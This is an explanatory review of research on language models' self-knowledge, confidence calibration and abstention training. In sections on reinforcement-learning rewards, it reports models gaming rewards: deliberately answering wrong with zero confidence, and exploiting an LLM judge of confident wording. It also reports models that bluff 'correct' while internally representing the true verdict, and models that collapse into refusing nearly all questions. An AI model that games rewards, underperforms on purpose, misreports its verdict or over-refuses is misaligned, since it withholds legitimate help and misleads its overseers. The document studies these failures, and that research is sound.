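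Simple properties of the question's text, such as its length and readability, sometimes predicted whether a model's answer was correct at least as well as the model's own judgments did. A classifier trained on these properties reached an AUROC of 0.66 on LegalBench, where Gemini Flash's judgments scored 0.47. On MATH and MMLU-Pro, it matched GPT-4o at about 0.63. But on SQuAD it scored 0.50, no better than chance, while GPT-4o reached 0.73, so GPT-4o must have used more than these properties.

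The study's main limit is that yes-or-no answers can hide small differences in confidence. In the 2022 test, model A's confidence averaged 46% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only model B could answer. As yes-or-no answers, both averages would become "no", which would hide A's self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting therefore have good evidence that the self-assessments users can get by asking a model are hardly specific to that model, but they can't rule out weak self-knowledge inside it.

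It is also unclear how much there was to find. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which studies how well models predict their own behaviour, estimates the share of behaviour specific to a model as

1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.90 and *c* is 0.95, only about 10% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. That share is an upper limit on what the model could report about itself. A test of self-knowledge can therefore show little if the models it compares behave almost alike.

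### GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence

Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, published as a preprint in March 2026, seem to support the opposite view. They tested how well GPT-4o's confidence in its chosen answer and the question's difficulty each predicted whether the model would later abstain. On a scale where 0 means no improvement over always predicting the average abstention rate, confidence scored 0.106 and difficulty 0.019. Adding difficulty to confidence barely improved the prediction. The question's topic and how easily Wikipedia searches found relevant text were also much weaker predictors than confidence.

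However, "difficulty" here means GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 runs with the answer options in different orders, so it describes GPT-4o as much as the question. Confidence came from a single run, with the options in one order. The comparison shows that GPT-4o's abstention depended more on how sure it was in that run than on how often it got the question right across the 20 runs. It does not show that GPT-4o's confidence differed from what other models would have reported.

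A supplementary analysis comes closer to that question. It predicted when Gemma 3 27B would abstain, using GPT-4o's success rate as the measure of difficulty, and scored 0.026. Adding Gemma's own confidence raised the score to 0.084, so Gemma's abstentions depended on something that GPT-4o's results did not capture. But the analysis again predicted abstention, and a model's abstentions can depend on factors specific to that model without matching the questions it would get wrong.

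Correlations also leave open whether confidence causes abstention or only accompanies it. To test this, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activations. They couldn't do the same with GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't make its activations available. They selected 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers then subtracted the average activations for the low-confidence group from those for the high-confidence group to get a direction from low to high confidence.

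They then shifted Gemma's activations slightly along this direction, or against it, while the model processed 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without any shift, on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The questions were the same each time, so their difficulty cannot explain the change.

This is good evidence that an internal signal controls abstention, but it is less clear that the signal is only confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing Gemma's preference for its answer with its preference for abstaining, so the direction may partly represent a readiness to abstain. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their measure of those shifts includes the probability of the abstention option, which is very close to the outcome they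 were explaining.

The signal was also a poor guide to errors. When the push towards low confidence made Gemma withhold two thirds of its answers, 59% of the rest were right, compared with 54% when it answered nearly everything. In the ordinary test, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, which raised its accuracy only from 64% to 69%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, about three in five of those it withheld would have been right. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence drives these decisions, rather than any privileged access to whether an answer is correct. Their findings are compatible with those of Moran and Whiting, because a model can act on its confidence even if that confidence contains little information about the gaps in its knowledge.

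### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Training can make a model's confidence much more accurate, which raises the question of what the model learns. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated at 0.04 with that probability. After training, the prediction from a trained output on each model correlated at 0.73. Part of the gain may come from using a trained output instead of a number the model writes.

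The researchers compared these predictions with the models' consistency, which is 1 if a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads its probability evenly across the options. A model that puts all its probability on the right option is both accurate and consistent, but a model that puts 97% on a wrong option is almost as consistent, even though it gives the right option at most 3%.

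On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option, and never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, unlike the test questions in the other subjects. When the researchers gave medical and science questions to models trained on arithmetic, confidence again followed consistency. Across all the test questions, confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy more closely as questions got further from the training data. The correlation was only moderate (0.49), and the researchers measured distance with a single method, so other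 differences between the subjects probably mattered too.

Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency a first-person form of self-knowledge, because the model detects how settled its own answer is. Tracking accuracy is closer to a third-person form, in which the model learns from its record, as an outside observer could, that it does well on some kinds of question and badly on others. The 2022 models may also have learned to recognize their own successes this way, since each had trained on its own trivia results.

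A model that knows how consistent its answers are will still miss the mistakes it makes consistently. This knowledge may also be less specific to the model than it sounds, because most other models may answer the same questions inconsistently too. The reported correlations compare each model's confidence with its own consistency, so they don't show whether another model's consistency would have predicted that confidence just as well.

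### When shared difficulty is enough

The two imaginary models with different knowledge of history show how much a model can gain from recognising only which questions are hard for both. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, so that answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Each model answers the 40 easy questions, abstains on the rest and earns 40 points. Perfect self-knowledge would earn 50, and answering every question would lose 100. Real models recognise difficulty far less reliably, but they tend to fail on the same common questions, so even a sense of difficulty that isn't specific to the model can prevent many errors on those questions.

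That advantage disappears when models have different gaps in their knowledge. If 50 of the 100 questions were about Portuguese history and 50 about Polish history, both models would give 50% confidence throughout and score zero, while a model with perfect self-knowledge would still score 50. Similar gaps could arise when one model's training data ends earlier than another's, or when a developer leaves out a specialised archive that other developers include.

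Companies that send each question to whichever model is more confident depend on this kind of self-knowledge. On the original 100 questions, A and B would always be equally confident, so the company would choose between them at random and expect 50 right answers, as many as from either model alone. If each model knew its own strengths, the company would get 60. Moran and Whiting's pairwise results suggest that asking current models whether they can answer a question would gain few of those 10 extra right answers, unless a model solves the problem first.

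The company could choose between the models more safely by comparing each one's record of graded answers on similar questions. The results of Yax and colleagues suggest that such a record helps mainly with questions close to those it covers, so the company would need graded answers in Polish history as well as Portuguese.

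## Reinforcement learning that makes models overconfident, and rewards that correct it

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually pays a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model also states its confidence. Let *p* be its chance of being right and *q* the confidence it states. Its expected reward is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

The average reward does not depend on the stated confidence *q*. A model that is right 70% of the time receives an average reward of 0.7 whether its stated confidence is 10%, 70% or 100%. It can increase its reward only by being right more often, so training on this reward improves accuracy but does not stop stated confidence from drifting away from it.

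GRPO, a common training algorithm, can push a model's stated confidence upwards. It samples a group of replies to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This reinforces the whole reply, including any statement of confidence. If right replies tend to sound surer than wrong ones, training for accuracy also makes the model sound surer, and it may sound just as sure on questions it can't answer. The reward also makes the probabilities of the answers themselves more extreme, as it can in preference training.

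### Confidence before and after training

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked this process in the open model Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning switched off. They trained the model with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of mathematics questions. The table gives averages over the five sets, with confidence measured in two ways.

| Confidence measure | Training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
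|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that this kind of training severely damages calibration, and report that the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Yet calibration error fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence. They note that it can fall just because accuracy rises, so they also calculate an error that counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.

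The rise is hard to interpret. Under the paper's formula, the restricted error adds up only some of the gaps in the full calibration error, so it cannot be larger, but the restricted error is reported as 0.362 and the full error as 0.248. Perhaps the 0.362 is an average over only the answers in the overconfident groups.

The model's accuracy rose by 11 points. If the model was overconfident and its stated confidence had stayed constant, this gain would have reduced its calibration error by 0.11. The error fell by only 0.063, which suggests that stated confidence rose by about 5 points. The fall in AUROC is more worrying for users, because after training the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

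When Ma and colleagues trained the model on programming, however, AUROC rose on all three test sets, for example from 0.659 to 0.788 on one version of LiveCodeBench. Rewarding only right answers can therefore damage a model's ability to recognise its mistakes, but doesn't always.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when one objective trains both. Suppose a model gives ten replies to a question, four right ones at 90% confidence and six wrong ones at 80%. Its accuracy is 40% and its average confidence is 84%. Giving more of the 80% replies would lower its average confidence, but those replies are wrong. Training for accuracy makes the 90% replies more likely, which raises average confidence further.

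In the same example, if training replaces one wrong reply with a right one at 90% confidence, accuracy rises to 50% but average confidence rises only to 85%, so the gap between them shrinks from 44 points to 35. The paper's proof doesn't account for this improvement because it treats accuracy as fixed when deriving how to improve calibration. The proof helps explain why a combined objective might sacrifice right answers, but not why training for accuracy alone would make overconfidence worse.

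Reinforcement learning makes a model overconfident only if the model's confidence spreads to questions on which its accuracy does not improve. Ma and colleagues suggest an explanation like this, in which training makes the model nearly certain on the problems it practises, and the certainty extends to similar problems where the same approach gives a wrong answer.

### Does longer reasoning improve self-assessment?

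Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also trains current models to reason at length, which gives them more chances to notice a mistake. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models on six datasets with counterparts that answer without extended reasoning. The reasoning models' confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

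By contrast, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The benchmark includes questions that a model should decline, for instance because information is missing or a premise is false. The survey by Liu and colleagues also cites a finding that reasoning models can reinforce their own errors through flawed reflection, and it describes the effect of post-training on self-assessment as unclear.

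These results may be compatible because the tasks differ. A long attempt at an ordinary problem can expose a step that fails, but on a question with no answer, it may help the model construct one. Reasoning models also differ from other models in their training, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to separating them, because it varies the reasoning effort of a single model. On factual questions that Beam declined at low effort, it gave a wrong answer at high effort 41% of the time. This fell to 12% after reinforcement learning that rewarded abstention. Part of the drop may have occurred because Beam declined different questions at low effort after this training, but the result suggests that training can largely counter the tendency to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when reasoning effort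 increases.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a small change to the reward. Let *y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is correctness minus the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one −*q*². The expected reward is

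*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals its chance of being right, *p*. The average is then *p*². A model with a 70% chance of being right receives 0.49 on average if it reports 70%, and 0.40 if it reports either 100% or 40%. If it improves its chance to 80% and reports 80%, it receives 0.64. The model therefore gains both by being right more often and by reporting its true chance.

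The reward can also be derived from error penalties. We draw a confidence threshold *t* at random, with low thresholds more likely than high ones (in proportion to 1 − *t*), and let the model answer only if its stated confidence exceeds *t*. If each wrong answer incurs the penalty that matches the threshold, the model's average score over all draws is exactly the reward above. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that other ways of weighting the thresholds also produce rewards that a model maximizes, on average, by stating its confidence honestly.

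They also show why the correctness term is needed. If the reward were just −(*q* − *y*)², an answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn at best −0.21 on average. The model could instead earn 0, the highest possible score, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

A correctness term that is too small causes a milder version of the problem. If the squared gap counts *k* times, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being correct receives an average reward of *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*). With *k* = 2, this is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so the model gets a higher reward by deliberately answering hard questions wrongly and reporting zero confidence, which earns zero. With *k* at most 1, deliberate wrong answers never earn more than honest ones on average.

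### What the reward costs in accuracy

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of reading questions with some of the source texts removed, and on the easiest part of DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy |
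|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus squared gap | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared gap | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Minus squared gap, no correctness term | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The reward that Damani and colleagues proposed kept nearly all the accuracy. Across four question sets split by difficulty, accuracy was lower than with the correctness-only reward in nine of ten groups, but never by much more than 2 points. Among the reading questions, the hard ones had the largest relative drop in accuracy when the penalty was doubled, as the theory predicts. Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy on DeepMath to almost zero at every level of difficulty but hardly changed it on a third set, BigMath, so models don't always exploit a reward that can be exploited this way.

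A theoretically sound reward can also fail in practice. A reward that penalises confident errors more steeply meets all of Tan and colleagues' conditions, yet it reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%. The proofs show which behaviour maximises the reward, but they don't show that training will produce it.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' calibration reward and found a larger loss of accuracy. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for the model trained on correctness alone and asked for its confidence. This is a difference of about two problems, since AIME 2024 has only 30. Over all five mathematics sets, accuracy averaged 56.5% against 57.4%, and the calibration reward gave higher accuracy on three of them. The loss was more consistent in programming, where accuracy fell on all three sets, by 5 points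 on one.

Calibration error for stated confidence on the mathematics sets fell from 0.372 to 0.139, and AUROC rose from 0.532 to 0.753. The rise in AUROC means the model became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Merely stating lower confidence would have improved only the calibration error.

Ma and colleagues propose rewarding the solution and the confidence separately. The model writes its solution and then a confidence number, and the reward for the number changes only how the model writes that part. This reward compares the number with a mixture of whether the answer was right and what share of the sampled answers to the same question were right. Calibration error averaged 0.128, and accuracy averaged 60.8%, about the same as the 60.4% reached by the model rewarded only for correctness when it wasn't asked for a confidence number. Ma and colleagues tested their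 own method on only one base model, but the result is good evidence that a model can be trained to report its confidence more accurately without getting fewer answers right.

### Paying models to abstain

Developers can also directly reward a model for abstaining. Reflection, the company that makes Beam, gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%, the same threshold as with an error penalty of 1.

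Beam rarely declined questions at first, so the reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Reflection therefore began with example replies, two thirds abstentions and one third right answers, sampled from an earlier version of Beam that had already had such training. For the reinforcement learning, it chose factual questions on which Beam's 16 attempts did not all earn the same reward. When Beam always answers a question correctly or always declines it, the algorithm has no difference in reward to learn from.

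An earlier scheme with five reward levels had failed. It gave the highest reward to confident right answers and the lowest to confident wrong ones, with hedged answers and abstentions in between. A language model judged confidence from the wording of each reply, and Beam learned to exploit those judgments.

Reflection charts the shares of right, wrong and declined answers during training but does not tabulate them. Confident errors became less common, while accuracy on questions Beam could already answer stayed roughly the same. Reflection says the training changed when Beam answers but not its knowledge. If accuracy on those questions held up, Beam must have declined mainly questions it would have got wrong. But that evidence comes from only 117 test questions, grouped by how often Beam had answered them correctly before training.

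Rewarding abstention has worked less well elsewhere. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions with a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know". After training, Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question. Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions. If it had previously answered everything, its right answers fell from 67.5% to 48.7%, so nearly half of the answers it withheld would have been right. Its decisions to answer or abstain would then have an AUROC of about 0.70, which is useful but far from precise.

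An even smaller reward than Granite's can have the same effect. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), search agents (models that look up information before answering) received a reward of 0.05 for refusing, and those trained from scratch refused 99.9% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, refusing gives a higher average reward only when the chance of answering correctly is below 5%. A likely explanation is that untrained agents failed so often that refusing earned them more than trying, and once they always refused, they had no chance to improve.

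*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for either admitting uncertainty or answering correctly, so declining every question would have earned the maximum reward. Yet the model declined only 55.2% of the questions in PopQA and 27.5% of those in GPQA. The paper's explanation is that keeping the answers it was confident in required less change to the model's behaviour than refusing everything. If so, how often the model declined depended on how much training changed it, and longer training with the same reward might have produced far more refusals.

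### Bluffing and the average chance of success

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer a rule for when training ends in collapse. They start with a model that must say whether a computer program is correct. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. No test can confirm "correct". Suppose an unchecked "correct" earns a reward of *b*, a confirmed bug earns *r*, and the model's attempts to show a bug succeed with probability *p*. On a buggy program, an honest attempt to show the bug earns *pr* on average and bluffing with "correct" earns *b*, so the model should learn to bluff when *pr* is less than *b*.

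Abstention has the same form, with "I don't know" as the unchecked reply and an answer as the attempt. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on school mathematics with a small Qwen model that solved 70% of the problems it attempted. No run in this or their other tasks collapsed when *pr* was above *b*. When *pr* was far enough below *b*, every run in the mathematics test collapsed, meaning the model answered at most 20% of the problems. In some of the other tasks, runs with *pr* slightly below *b* could avoid collapse, because training sometimes raised *p* before the model stopped making attempts.

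Their rule uses the model's average chance of success, measured before training. A model that could distinguish the problems it can solve from those it can't would keep answering the ones it nearly always gets right, even when "I don't know" earns a higher reward than its average attempt. If the model stops answering almost entirely, that suggests training changed its general tendency to answer instead of making use of its ability to tell which problems it can solve.

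A model that has learned to bluff may still represent the true verdict internally. In a logic task, a simple classifier fitted to a model's internal activations before training could still identify the true verdict after the model had learned to bluff. Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily also did harm. When *pr* was three times *b*, two programming models called correct programs correct only about half the time.

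### Selective answering or general caution

Terven and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B and compared four versions of reinforcement learning with two ways of filtering a fixed model's answers. They trained with confidence thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested at 65% and 85%. The table shows the version of reinforcement learning with the best results. The simple filter uses the original model's rescaled P(True), and the learned selector is a separate component trained to recognise right answers.

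| Method | TriviaQA, answered | TriviaQA, wrong among answers | NQ-Open, answered | NQ-Open, wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model gave about 28 fewer wrong answers per 100 TriviaQA questions, but also about 24 fewer right ones, a loss of more than half of the original model's right answers. The answers it still gave were more reliable because wrong answers fell by a larger share than right ones. The simple filter, which needs no retraining, scored slightly higher on average.

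The stated threshold also had little effect on how often the trained model answered. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points. The reduction was 2.2 points for a version whose training reward did not depend on the threshold, so tying the reward to the threshold had no visible effect on this behaviour.

Terven and colleagues identify one obstacle. Their reward gives a right answer 1 point more than a wrong one at every threshold, and the algorithm uses only the differences in reward between replies to the same question. The threshold therefore affects what the model learns only when at least one of the eight sampled replies abstains. This is consistent with Reflection's decision to teach Beam some abstentions first. The results varied so much between runs that they don't rule out success with a different method.

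### New kinds of question

Most of this evidence comes from questions that resemble the training questions. Ma and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics, then did the same for programming. Damani and colleagues reported that their reward also improved calibration on unfamiliar question sets without reducing accuracy. But Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence followed accuracy less closely as questions differed more from the training data.

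During training, Reflection tested Beam on 600 questions from AA-Omniscience, an outside company's benchmark. The finished model had a net score of 10.8, higher than Nemotron 3 Ultra's 8.6 but well below GLM 5.3's 22.6. These scores depend on both knowledge and abstention, so they don't show how well Beam's training carried over to the benchmark.

Terven and colleagues' results on NQ-Open are more informative because they separate ranking answers from deciding whether to give them. The learned selector had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.648 for the original model's P(True), so some of what it had learned about recognising errors carried over to a new question set. But its probabilities, rescaled to fit TriviaQA, were too high for NQ-Open. At the 65% threshold, 45.7% of the answers it released were wrong. Answering is worthwhile only if at most 35% are wrong, which helps explain why the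 selector scored below a system that never answers. Correcting the scale would require graded questions from NQ-Open.
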